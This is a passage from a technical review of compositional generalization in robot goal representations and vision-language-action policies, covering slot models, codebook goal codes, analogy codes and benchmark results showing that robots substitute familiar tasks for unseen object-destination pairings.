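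In the 2022 study, the codes were highly disentangled on familiar combinations. On held-out ones, the encoder placed images too close to combinations from training, so the code was already wrong before it reached the decoder. The same shift appeared when Montero and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true attribute values. They also repeated the test with the circle and got the same good result, but when they used squares and triangles and left only squares out of the middle, the redesigned decoder no longer helped. A model with a discrete code for shape failed on dSprites too.

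Other work supports this. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022), baseline models given a new colour-shape pair usually got the colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found encoders unreliable outside the training distribution regardless of how disentangled they were. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that the negative studies represented each attribute with a single number, and argues for using a vector instead. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still called the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization unclear.

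### Adding slots

Wiedemer and colleagues showed that slots can help a network recombine whole objects. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tests whether slots also help with the attributes of a single object. It compares Slot Attention with an autoencoder that has no slots, measuring the squared error of the reconstructed images.

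| Left out of training | Slots: training | Slots: held out | No slots: training | No slots: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill shape in half of the colours | 1.6 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 180.3 |
| Heart shape at half of the rotations | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Four block shapes at half of the rotations | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

In the pill test, people can barely see errors below about 20, so the slot model succeeded and the other model failed badly. The slot model did less well on the heart. It seemed to identify the shape and angle but drew the heart imperfectly, perhaps because the dip at the top looks like a new feature when it points in a new direction.

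The block shapes were designed to check this. They are pentominoes, the twelve figures made from five equal squares, and have only straight edges and right angles. When one pentomino appears at a new rotation, its local features have therefore already appeared at that angle in other pentominoes. A simplified single-slot model reconstructed these new combinations of shape and rotation well.

However, a code that allows good reconstruction can still be hard for another network to use. Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the shape from the single-slot model's code, and its accuracy fell from 97.7% on familiar combinations to 49.9% on held-out ones. The decoder could draw a pentomino at a new angle from a code that the classifier classified incorrectly about half the time. The study used one training run per test, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large. It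 matters for goals because a policy, like a classifier, has to extract particular attributes from the code.

### A perfect code with an imperfect reader

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* compares codes in more realistic scenes. Kapl and colleagues trained networks to answer questions about images, such as what material an object is made of. In CLEVRTex, one of their three simulated worlds, objects vary across eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, giving 192 combinations. The researchers reserved 20% of these combinations for the test and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. Each training set had 40,000 images, so the sets differed only in the variety of objects.

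The reader, a transformer with either two or five layers, answered the questions. It received the image in one of three forms: 256 vectors from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that describes an image patch by patch; seven slots computed from those vectors; or the true properties of every object. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations in CLEVRTex. The rows for slots show the change from DINOv2 in percentage points.

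| Reader and input | Trained on 80% | Trained on 40% | Trained on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, DINOv2 | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Small, slots | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| Small, true properties | 94.6% | 89.0% | 70.2% |
| Larger, DINOv2 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Larger, slots | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Larger, true properties | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |

Slots clearly helped the small reader, but the larger one could extract much of the same information from the patches. The reader also needed about four times as much computation to process the patches. When Kapl and colleagues compressed the patches to seven vectors to match the slots, accuracy was 8 to 17 points higher with slots for the small reader and 2 to 5 points higher for the larger one. Slots had a much smaller advantage over the full set of patches in the other two worlds, where they changed the small reader's accuracy by −0.3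 to +1.6 points.

The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Nearly all the models did at least as well on unseen combinations when trained on about 16,000 images from the most varied set as when trained on 40,000 from the set with intermediate variety.

Part of the problem lies outside the code. Given the objects' true properties, the larger reader answered over 99% of questions about familiar objects correctly at every level of training variety, but its accuracy on unseen objects fell to 76.2%. Even the least varied training set contained about 38 kinds of object, more than twice the 17 well-chosen kinds that an additive rule would need.

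A likely reason is that the reader learned shortcuts. With 38 kinds of object and 24 pairs of shape and size, each pair comes in fewer than two materials on average, so a reader can often predict the material from the shape and size without looking it up. Results for a reader given only the questions support this. As variety fell, its accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on familiar objects but stayed at about 42% on unseen ones.

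### Goals built from a codebook

None of these codes told an agent what to do. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, applied a factored code to goals directly. Their method, DGRL, turns a goal image into a combination of entries from a learned codebook:

1. An encoder converts the image into a vector z.
2. The method cuts z into G segments of equal length, c₁ to c_G.
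3. It replaces each segment with the nearest of the L entries in the codebook.
4. It joins the chosen entries into the final code, q(g), which the policy receives as its goal.

A small codebook can describe many goals. Two segments and 256 entries give 256² = 65,536 possible codes. Ideally, a new goal will be encoded as a new combination of entries that the policy has already learned to interpret.

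To keep the segments close to their entries, training adds the loss

(β/G) Σ_i ‖c_i − e_i‖²,

where e_i is the entry chosen for segment i and β sets the strength of the loss. The loss moves only the segments. The entries follow separately, each shifting a little towards the segments that choose it. The agent can also earn a reward equal to the fraction of segments on which the codes of the current image and the goal image agree. With 16 segments, 12 matches give a reward of 0.75.

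Segments can roughly specialise in attributes such as colour or shape, even though nothing in the loss assigns them these roles. When Islam and colleagues trained a two-segment code on coloured digits, one segment mostly captured the digit's shape and the other its colour. In images of a real robot arm, changing one of eight segments turned a lamp orange, and changing another made the arm point left. Some of the resulting images showed combinations the decoder had not seen in training. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often such changes worked.

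Islam and colleagues' main test of new goals used mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. An agent learned to reach 8 or 16 positions in a spiral maze and then had to reach four others. It lost 1 point for each step and gained 5 for reaching the goal. They plotted how many steps the agents took to reach all the test goals, and the discrete code did better than a continuous one on this measure. They give no success rates for these goals.

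This result provides little evidence about generalization to held-out combinations of attributes. The goals were single positions, and the encoder was pretrained on random walks that covered most of the grid, so it had probably seen the test positions, which were new only to the policy. The two agents also received different bonus rewards, one based on matching segments and the other on the distance between continuous codes, so the code may not account for the whole difference in their results.

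The number of segments also mattered. In a task where the agent must find a key to unlock a room, an existing method scored 0.93 on its own, 0.96 with a 16-segment code and 0.70 with an 8-segment code. The existing method's standard deviation was 0.06, so only the drop with 8 segments is larger than the noise.

### How rounding can turn a red pear into a red apple

Islam and colleagues introduce their method with a robot that picks up fruit, such as a red apple or a green pear. A simplified version of this example shows how a discrete code can lose an attribute. Let red be +1 and green −1, and let apple be +1 and pear −1. Training contains only red apples (+1, +1) and green pears (−1, −1). Suppose the encoder has learned two segments of one number each:

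c₁ = colour, c₂ = 0.9 · colour + 0.1 · shape.

The codebook has two entries, +1 and −1.

| Fruit | c₁ | c₂ | Code after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple (trained) | 1 | 1 | (+1, +1) |
| Green pear (trained) | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Red pear (held out) | 1 | 0.8 | (+1, +1) |
| Green apple (held out) | −1 | −0.8 | (−1, −1) |

On the training fruits, every segment matches its entry exactly, so the loss is zero, and the two goals have different codes. But the red pear gets the same code as the red apple. The policy therefore receives the same input whether someone asks for a red pear or a red apple, and no improvement to the policy can let it distinguish the two requests. The reward doesn't distinguish the fruits either. If someone asks for a red pear and the robot picks up the red apple, both segments match and it earns the full reward of 1.

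The training data cannot rule out this encoder. If c₂ = w · colour + (1 − w) · shape, every value of w gives +1 for the red apple and −1 for the green pear. For the red pear, c₂ is 2w − 1, so the code is right if w is below 0.5 and wrong if it is above. This is the same underspecification as in the cube-and-plate table, but here it affects the encoder, before the policy acts.

Without rounding, the red pear's code would be (1, 0.8), which differs slightly from the red apple's. A continuous policy could in principle use this difference, although nothing in its training would have taught it to. Rounding removes the difference. Training the encoder on pictures of red pears might not help, because the loss would pull c₂ from 0.8 towards 1. Only another part of the training, such as a requirement to reconstruct the image, would push the encoder to keep the shape.

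If the second segment did encode shape, the red pear would get the code (+1, −1), a new combination of familiar entries. The policy could then fetch the right fruit, but it might still fetch an apple, because it learned to act on (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which it could tell apart using either segment alone.

### The theorem on unseen goals

Islam and colleagues also prove a bound on how well an agent performs on goals it hasn't seen. Let J(g) be the agent's expected total reward for goal g, and let g₁ to g_n be the training goals. With probability at least 1 − δ,

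E[J(q(g))] ≥ (1/n) Σ J(q(g_i)) − c √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

Without rounding, q(g) becomes g and the bound is lower by a further ω. For each group of goals with the same code, the agent's average reward on the training goals may differ from its average reward on fresh goals, and ω is this difference averaged over the training goals. Rounding removes ω because the agent can no longer distinguish between goals in the same group. As the number of training goals grows, ω and the advantage of rounding both shrink to zero.

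The paper's abstract describes this as a result about out-of-distribution goals, but in the proof the training goals and the unseen goals come from the same distribution ρ_g. An unseen goal is just a new sample, like another photograph of a red apple. The theorem therefore does not cover held-out combinations. If training excludes red pears, for example, ρ_g gives them a probability of zero, and they contribute nothing to the average on the left.

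The proof's measure of success would also hide the red-pear error. It evaluates J at q(g), and J includes the reward as well as the policy's input, so an agent asked for a red pear would be scored against the rounded goal and would get a full score for fetching a red apple.

The bound also weakens as more codes are used, because the proof shows that c contains the square root of the number of codes in use. At 95% confidence, the subtracted term is smaller than the highest possible expected reward only if there are more than about seven training goals per code. That is around 30 goals for the four fruits, but nearly half a million if goals use all 65,536 codes of the two-segment example. The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful when there are far fewer training goals than combinations, which is when compositional generalization matters most.

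### Reusing a change in a new context

A goal code can also describe what has to change rather than what the final scene looks like. Opening a drawer, for example, is much the same task whether a nearby window is open or closed. In *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed such a code for agents that learn only from recorded behaviour. They call the change an analogy and the rest of the scene the context, and they want the agent to combine a familiar analogy with a familiar context when the two never occurred together.

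Their code builds on the temporal distance d(x, g), the number of steps that an ideal agent needs to get from state x to state g. For a start s and a goal g, the analogy is the function

α(x) = d(x, g) − d(x, s),

which measures how much harder the goal is to reach than the start from every possible state x. Suppose that opening or closing the drawer takes 10 steps and doing the same with the window takes another 10. Let x be a state with the drawer closed and the window open. If the task is to open the drawer while the window stays closed, then α(x) = 20 − 10 = 10. If the window stays open, α(x) = 10 − 0 = 10. The window's contribution cancels, so both tasks get the same code.

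In practice, the agent can't compute this function for every state. Kim and colleagues approximate d(x, g) by the dot product of two learned vectors, u(x) · v(g), so α(x) becomes u(x) · (v(g) − v(s)). The code is then v(g) − v(s).

They also changed the networks that read the code. The value function has the bilinear form

V(s, g) = A(s) · B(v(g) − v(s)),

where A and B each produce a short vector, and the policy is built in a similar way. The simplest case, in which A and B are single numbers, shows why this can help. In a 2×2 table with entries V(i, j) = A_i B_j, three non-zero cells determine the fourth, since V(2,2) = V(1,2) V(2,1) / V(1,1). This is the multiplicative counterpart of the additive rule. Longer vectors allow more complicated tables but require more cells.

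The researchers tested the agents on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. For two of the tasks, they also removed particular pairs of change and context from the recordings. They removed three pairs from a scene with a drawer and a window, including opening the drawer while the window was closed and unlocked, and five from a puzzle with buttons.

An agent can sometimes avoid a missing pair by taking a detour. For example, it can lock the window, open the drawer and unlock the window again, using only familiar pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore counted direct successes separately. The table shows these, with all successes in brackets.

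| Goal code and policy | Average score, eight tasks | Removed pairs, scene | Removed pairs, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the goal alone, ordinary policy | 39.3 | 45% (87%) | 35% (62%) |
| Analogy code, ordinary policy | 39.6 | 48% (86%) | 66% (95%) |
| Analogy code, bilinear policy | 56.3 | 73% (94%) | 80% (100%) |

On average, the new code made almost no difference unless the policy and value function changed as well. The bilinear agent had about 20% fewer parameters than the ordinary one, so its advantage did not come from greater size. But in the puzzle, the new code nearly doubled the rate of direct success even with an ordinary policy. The results on removed pairs come from only four training runs each and have standard deviations of roughly 8 to 17 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

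In a detour, unlike a substitution, the agent still reaches the requested goal. The agent with the analogy code and an ordinary policy took a detour to the goal in 38% of trials in the scene. An ordinary success rate would not have shown this reliance on familiar behaviour.

The method works best when a task can be cleanly divided into what changes and what doesn't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real environments may violate this assumption and that the learned code may still depend on the context. Their test also combines a task with its surroundings, rather than two attributes of the goal as in the red pear example.

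### Separating code errors from policy errors

When an agent brings an apple instead of a pear, the error may be in the goal code or in the policy that uses it. In a code error, the encoder fails to distinguish the requested goal from another one, as in the rounded code for the red pear. Better policy training can't recover an attribute that the code has lost. In a policy error, the code is right but the policy acts on it wrongly. If the policy ignores part of the code, for example, a better encoder won't help. The agent's behavior can look the same in both cases.

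The most direct way to tell whether errors come from the code or the policy is to replace the learned code with the true attributes, as Kapl and colleagues did for their reader. Any remaining errors come from the policy. To check the code itself, researchers can train a classifier to read the attributes from it. Montero and colleagues trained their pentomino classifier only on familiar combinations, so its 49.9% reflects the classifier's own failure to generalize as well as any fault in the code. A classifier trained on all combinations would show whether the code contains the attribute information at all.

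Tests of perception alone can understate how useful a code is to an agent. An encoder that encodes a square as an ellipse may do so in both the current image and the goal image, and the agent can then still match the two, as with Haramati and colleagues' brown cubes. An agent also needs only enough information to choose between the objects in front of it. If there is only one pear on the table, the code doesn't need to keep its colour.

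Such tests can also make a code look better than it would be in a robot policy. Kapl and colleagues asked about 42 questions per image, so the reader had to use the question. A robot policy may learn from scenes that each come with a single instruction, and can then do well in training without using the goal. A policy's mistakes also affect what it sees next, which doesn't happen to a network that answers questions about still images. Once the gripper has moved towards the apple, the camera shows a situation that in training always ended with picking up the apple.

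A complete test would vary the training data for the encoder and the policy independently. Researchers would train one encoder on all four fruits and another on only red apples and green pears. With each encoder, they would then train one policy on all four fruits and another on only those two. Islam and colleagues' maze experiment comes close to one of these four cases, since the encoder had probably seen everything and the policy had not, but its goals had no separate attributes to recombine.

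## What pretrained robot policies do when asked for an unseen combination

Most robot policies that follow written instructions now start from a large pretrained model. Such a model was trained on many captioned pictures of apples and pears in various colours, so it should be better at telling a red pear from a red apple than an encoder trained on two kinds of fruit. But the policy must also act on the difference, and it learns to act from a much smaller set of demonstrations.

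Most of the vision-language-action models (VLAs) below have two parts. A vision-language model converts the camera images and the instruction into vectors, and a smaller network, the action expert, converts the vectors into a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process. To use a VLA on a particular robot, researchers fine-tune it by continuing its training on demonstrations from that robot, often about 50 per task. In these studies, a held-out combination is one missing from the fine-tuning demonstrations, although it may have appeared in pretraining.

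Many researchers compare vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each. Leading models succeed in well over 90% of trials. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved slightly. High scores also don't require robot pretraining. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model without it scored 97.4%, about the same as versions with it.

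### Picking an object from an unfamiliar place

In their picking test, Emukpere and colleagues used an apple, an orange, a mug, a Rubik's cube and a marker, and held out two of five small table regions for each object. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, and measured its performance over 100 trials.

| Pairing of object and region | Right object held at the end | Any object grasped | Gripper ends within 5 cm of the right object |
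|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

An arm that ended up beside one of the five objects at random would have been near the right one in about 20% of trials. The measured rate was 2%, which suggests that the arm was systematically heading for the wrong place, perhaps a region where the named object had stood in training. Emukpere and colleagues did not record where the arm went, so their results don't show how many failures were substitutions.

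SmolVLA also grasped unreliably even on the trained pairings, with a success rate of 44%, compared with 90% when each object had only one region. But it reached the right object in every trial with a trained pairing, so the drop in reaching is better evidence than the drop in success.

Missing coverage alone cannot explain the failure. Training included 15 of the 25 pairings, and any two objects shared at least one region, so the table of pairings was connected, which allows an additive rule to determine the missing cells. But SmolVLA may not have needed a general rule to fit the training data. If every region held one object at a time and appeared in training with three different objects, only 12 or 13 arrangements of the five objects were possible. A policy could learn to recognise each arrangement as a whole and remember where the named object stands in it, but it would then have no basis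 for locating that object in a new arrangement.

Emukpere and colleagues also tried placing the objects anywhere on the table, which removes any fixed link between an object and a region. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of trials and reached the right object in 4%. With 100,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 1% and reached the right object in 4%. The larger π0.5 improved only from 4% to 6% success, but the researchers trained only its action expert, which may have limited what it could learn.

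Part of this failure was in the movement, since SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials even with one object on the table. Choosing the target was a separate problem. Adding a second object reduced the share of trials in which SmolVLA reached the correct object from 38% to 4%.

### New pairings of object and destination

Yang and colleagues used LIBERO's Goal suite to record what robots did instead of the requested task. The suite's ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the initial view which task it should do. Six of the tasks involve picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The researchers paired the same objects and destinations in five new ways, leaving out pairings that might be physically difficult.

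| | Cabinet top | Rack | Plate | Stove | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wine bottle** | trained | trained | tested | tested | |
| **Bowl** | trained | | trained | trained | |
| **Cream cheese** | tested | | tested | tested | trained |

The study tested four publicly released models already fine-tuned on LIBERO, with 150 trials per model for each pairing. It sorted the trials on new pairings by the first task the robot completed.

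| Model | Success on trained pairings | Success on new pairings | Trained task with the same object | Trained task with the same destination | Another trained task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

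Substitution accounts for more than half of every model's failures, and for about five in six of π0.5's. When π0.5 made this error, it usually picked up the right object but took it to a familiar place. For instance, it put the wine bottle on the rack when told to put it on the stove. π0 more often completed a familiar task at the right destination with the wrong object. In the two-by-two example, π0.5's usual error matches Rule B, which ignores the destination, and π0's matches Rule A, which ignores the object.

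The instruction clearly influenced the errors. Nearly all the wrong tasks that the robots completed shared the requested object or destination, although only two or three of the ten original tasks do so for each of the five requests. π0.5 also produced familiar behaviour when given an empty instruction, turning on the stove in one trial and putting the bowl on the plate in another.

Coverage does not predict which pairings succeed. The wine bottle and the bowl both go on the cabinet in training, which connects the wine bottle, through the bowl, to the plate and the stove. Cream cheese has no such link to its three new destinations. π0.5 did better on the connected pairings, averaging 65% for the wine bottle and 42% for the cream cheese, and π0 did slightly better on them (4% and 2%). But π0-FAST averaged under 1% for the wine bottle and 32% for the cream cheese, and most of its cream-cheese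 successes came from the plate, where it succeeded in 88% of trials. GR00T averaged 0% for the wine bottle and 3% for the cream cheese. Two wine-bottle pairings and three cream-cheese pairings are too few to separate the effect of coverage from the difficulty of each task.

The cream-cheese successes also show that models can do more than the Goal demonstrations determine under an additive rule. Some of the extra information may come from other LIBERO tasks, because the released π0.5 was trained on all four suites (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*). The rest would have to come from pretraining or from how the network generalises.

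Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models only on the four matching colour pairs in their cube-and-plate task, so other fine-tuning tasks could not have helped with the remaining twelve pairs. When they updated all of π0.5's weights, it succeeded in 100% of trials on the matching pairs and 8.4% on the other twelve. LoRA, which leaves the original vision-language weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, raised success on those twelve to 46.3%. It may have preserved more of the pretrained model's knowledge, although freezing the vision-language model entirely gave only 21.1%. None of these methods took π0 or GR00T above 3% on the twelve unseen pairs.

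Each cube started near the plate of its own colour, so a new pairing required the robot to carry a cube farther across the table than in any demonstration. This longer movement cannot be the main obstacle, because a different training method raised π0.5's success on the new pairings to 84.2% without adding demonstrations. On a real robot with the same colour scheme, ordinary fine-tuning gave 19 successes in 20 trials on matching pairs and 9 in 60 on non-matching pairs.

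### LIBERO-PRO and its missing instructions

The largest claim about memorization comes from Zhou and colleagues, who altered LIBERO tasks, including the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instruction and the task itself. They report that models scoring over 90% on LIBERO fall to 0.0% on the altered tasks. In one example, a model made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In another, it reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

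Chen and colleagues found a serious fault in part of this benchmark. When a test was supposed to change the task, the released code still gave the policy the original instruction, but the simulator checked whether the robot had completed the new task. A policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. The same fault affected the tests of rewording, in which policies received the original wording and could appear more robust than they were. It did not affect the tests with new positions, because the instruction should stay the same in those.

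Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and retested two released models, running 500 trials for each result below. The swap test exchanges the objects' positions, creating new pairings of object and position. The new-task test changes what the robot should do.

| Suite | π0.5, original | π0.5, swap | π0.5, new task | GR00T, original | GR00T, swap | GR00T, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
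| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The corrected scores on new tasks are well above zero but far below the scores on the original tasks. Rewording alone had little effect, and π0.5 still succeeded in at least 90% of trials in every suite. Most of the new tasks were feasible. In the Object suite, a simple program that read the instruction and knew the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 trials of the new tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

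Chen and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% or 100% of the original demonstrations, for the same number of steps each time. Quadrupling the data barely changed success in the swap test on three suites and lowered it on the fourth. As in the picking study, more demonstrations of the same kind did not teach the policy to choose the right target.

### What robots did in 381 altered tasks

Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes to find out what the robots did when they failed. An annotator compared the robot's behaviour in each trial with the original task, the requested task and other tasks from training. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, did what was asked or came close in 27%, and did nothing coherent in 4%.

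The table gives a selection of the changes. "Another trained task" includes a few trials that mixed parts of several tasks.

| Change | Trials | Original task | Another trained task | Requested task, or close | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: different object named | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: different destination named | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
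| Spatial: different object named | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: different destination named | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: target swaps places with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moves 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| All 381 trials | 381 | 200 | 64 | 101 | 16 |

The five rows with a single new object, new destination or swapped position come closest to tests of held-out combinations. In those 144 trials, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour 83% of the time and the request, at least approximately, 15% of the time. Not all five rows are strict tests. For example, one instruction was to put a plate on the cabinet, but in the Goal suite's demonstrations the robot pushed the plate and never picked it up.

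The overall figure of 69% includes trials with the 10 cm shift or a reworded description of the object's location, in which a familiar behaviour could still be right. Without those trials, the policies produced a familiar behaviour in 87% of 291 trials.

These judgements involve some interpretation, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two annotators agreed about whether the robot was following a familiar behaviour in 91% of these trials. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. When choosing among seven detailed labels, they agreed on 74% of trials.

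GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly in the same 381 tests, following a familiar behaviour in 73% of trials and the request in 14%, and acting incoherently in 13%. Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion but are not fully independent evidence, because both groups tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on versions of LIBERO.

Nine further trials tested the choice of object separately from the ability to reach it. The researchers swapped the target with another object and then moved that other object 10 cm, leaving the instruction unchanged. In all nine trials, π0.5 went to the other object, which now stood near the target's old place, and adjusted its movement to the 10 cm shift. It was therefore using the camera to guide its hand, even though it picked up the wrong object. Chen and colleagues conclude that such policies respond to both words and images but fail to combine them when choosing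 what to do.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects into a box, all with the objects in the same layout. The policy succeeded in 40 of 40 trials in that layout and 19 of 20 with a reworded instruction. It succeeded in 3 of 40 when the objects and box were moved, and in 4 of 20 when a coke can and a coffee can were swapped.

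### Old words in new layouts

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a test that separates colour words from position words. In a simulated coffee-making task, a robot had to choose between a red object and a blue one, with one above the other. Some instructions named the colour and others the position ("top" or "bottom"). The robots had trained with both kinds of instruction and both layouts, but at test the researchers paired each kind of instruction with the layout it had not appeared with in training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

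| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Each model failed differently. GR00T N1.6 followed position words perfectly but chose the right colour in only 5% of trials. In training, the red object had been at the bottom whenever the instruction contained "red", so the model apparently learned to move down when it received that word. Being-H0.5 tended to pick the upper object regardless of the instruction, so it scored high on both "top" and "red", because the red object was on top in the test. π0.5 often stopped partway. The researchers suggest that the word and the picture prompted opposite movements, which cancelled out.

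Averaging over the four instructions would hide these differences. GR00T N1.6 would score 52.5% and π0.5 would score 55%, both close to chance, even though GR00T followed a definite rule in every condition.

### Combining whole steps

Other studies test whether a robot can perform familiar steps in a new sequence. These differ from tests of attributes such as colour and destination because each step changes the starting situation for the next. A robot may perform the second step well, but only from the starting position used in training.

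The same 2026 paper tested this with a fast-food order. In training, the robot packed either a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test, it had to pack fries and then a drink.

| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The robots tended to reach for the burger first, as they had in every training sequence. This is a form of substitution, though the new order also required them to pick up the fries while the burger was still on the tray. Success on the trained sequences was also modest, so some of the failures on the new one were probably ordinary handling mistakes. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar failure in LIBERO, where a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when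 a single instruction combined the two tasks.

In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a VLA that had learned separate tasks and trained it further on a limited set of task sequences. It completed the tasks in the right order for 40.0% of the sequences it had trained on, 15.0% of new sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% of new sequences with no overlap.

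RoboCombine is a simulated benchmark in which models train only on 50 separate tasks and are then tested on 19 two-step sequences. When the models received the full instruction, the best of the four completed 10.0% and π0.5 completed 0.3%. When the researchers instead supplied one step at a time and signaled exactly when to move on, the best model's score rose to 19.7% and π0.5's to 1.6%. Most failures therefore remained even when the models no longer had to interpret the sequence.

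Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to where one step leaves the robot and the objects. In a separate comparison, returning the arm to its usual starting pose between steps raised success from 2.6% to 9.5%. This reset left objects where the first step had moved them, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

In their experiments on a real robot, giving one step at a time helped more. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 separate tasks and tested it on sequences of two to five tasks. One version also trained on some complete sequences and received the full instruction. Another had no training on sequences but received the steps one by one in the correct order, with a learned program deciding when to switch. The table gives the average progress through each sequence.

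| Test sequences | Trained on sequences, full instruction | Trained on separate tasks, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Used to train the first version | 57% | 52% |
| New, with partial overlap | 41% | 71% |
| New, without overlap | 5% | 77% |

The second version had not practised any of these sequences, so it probably scored higher in the lower rows because the tasks there were easier. The sequences without overlap had only two or three steps, while some of the others had five. Within each row, though, both versions were tested on the same sequences. In the last row, the robot evidently had most of the skills it needed but made little progress when it received the whole request at once.

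### Evidence of success

Some pretrained policies handle many unseen combinations. π0.5 completed just over half of Yang and colleagues' new object-destination pairings. It succeeded in 79% of trials placing cream cheese on the cabinet and 77% of trials placing the wine bottle on the stove, compared with 0% and 2% for its predecessor, π0. Newer models may be improving at this skill, but π0 and π0.5 differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

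Wider coverage during training can also make a large difference, as Wang and colleagues found with their three-step task. Most of the severe failures above came from narrow fine-tuning sets, such as four matching colour pairs or a single layout, so they don't show that a policy with broader training would fail in the same way.

The amount of pretraining is growing quickly too. *Riemann-1.0* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts both the robot's actions and the camera images that should follow them. Its pretraining data covers more than 200,000 hours, mainly first-person videos of people handling objects. The model scored 99.0% on LIBERO and 94.3% on RoboTwin 2.0, the collection from which Zhang and colleagues took their separate tasks. On RoboCasa-365, which has long, multi-step tasks, it scored 62.6%, 8.4 percentage points above the previous best method. In long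 tasks on real robots, it succeeded in 85.0% of trials.

These results are strong, and the RoboCasa-365 score suggests that large-scale experience helps robots carry out complex tasks. But all four figures are averages over whole sets of tasks, so they don't separate the difficulty of held-out combinations from other sources of difficulty. The LIBERO score is especially uninformative about new combinations, since π0.5 scored about 97% on LIBERO and still failed about half of the new pairings of LIBERO objects and destinations. Testing Sun and colleagues' model on the same five pairings would allow a direct comparison.

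### When nobody knows what pretraining contained

A pretrained policy may score well on a held-out combination because its pretraining data included an example of it. This is hard to rule out, since no one can easily list every combination of object, colour and destination in 200,000 hours of video.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a fine-tuned policy cannot put a blue cube on a green plate, then neither pretraining nor fine-tuning has given it a usable ability to do so, whatever the pretraining data contained. Researchers can also often trace the wrong behaviour to fine-tuning. For example, when π0.5 put the wine bottle on the rack, it was doing one of the ten tasks in the Goal suite, in the same scene where it had been trained on that task.

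However, a model that fails might have lost the ability to follow the instruction during fine-tuning, or it might never have had it. Testing the model before fine-tuning would help to distinguish these cases, but many models cannot control a new robot without some training on it.

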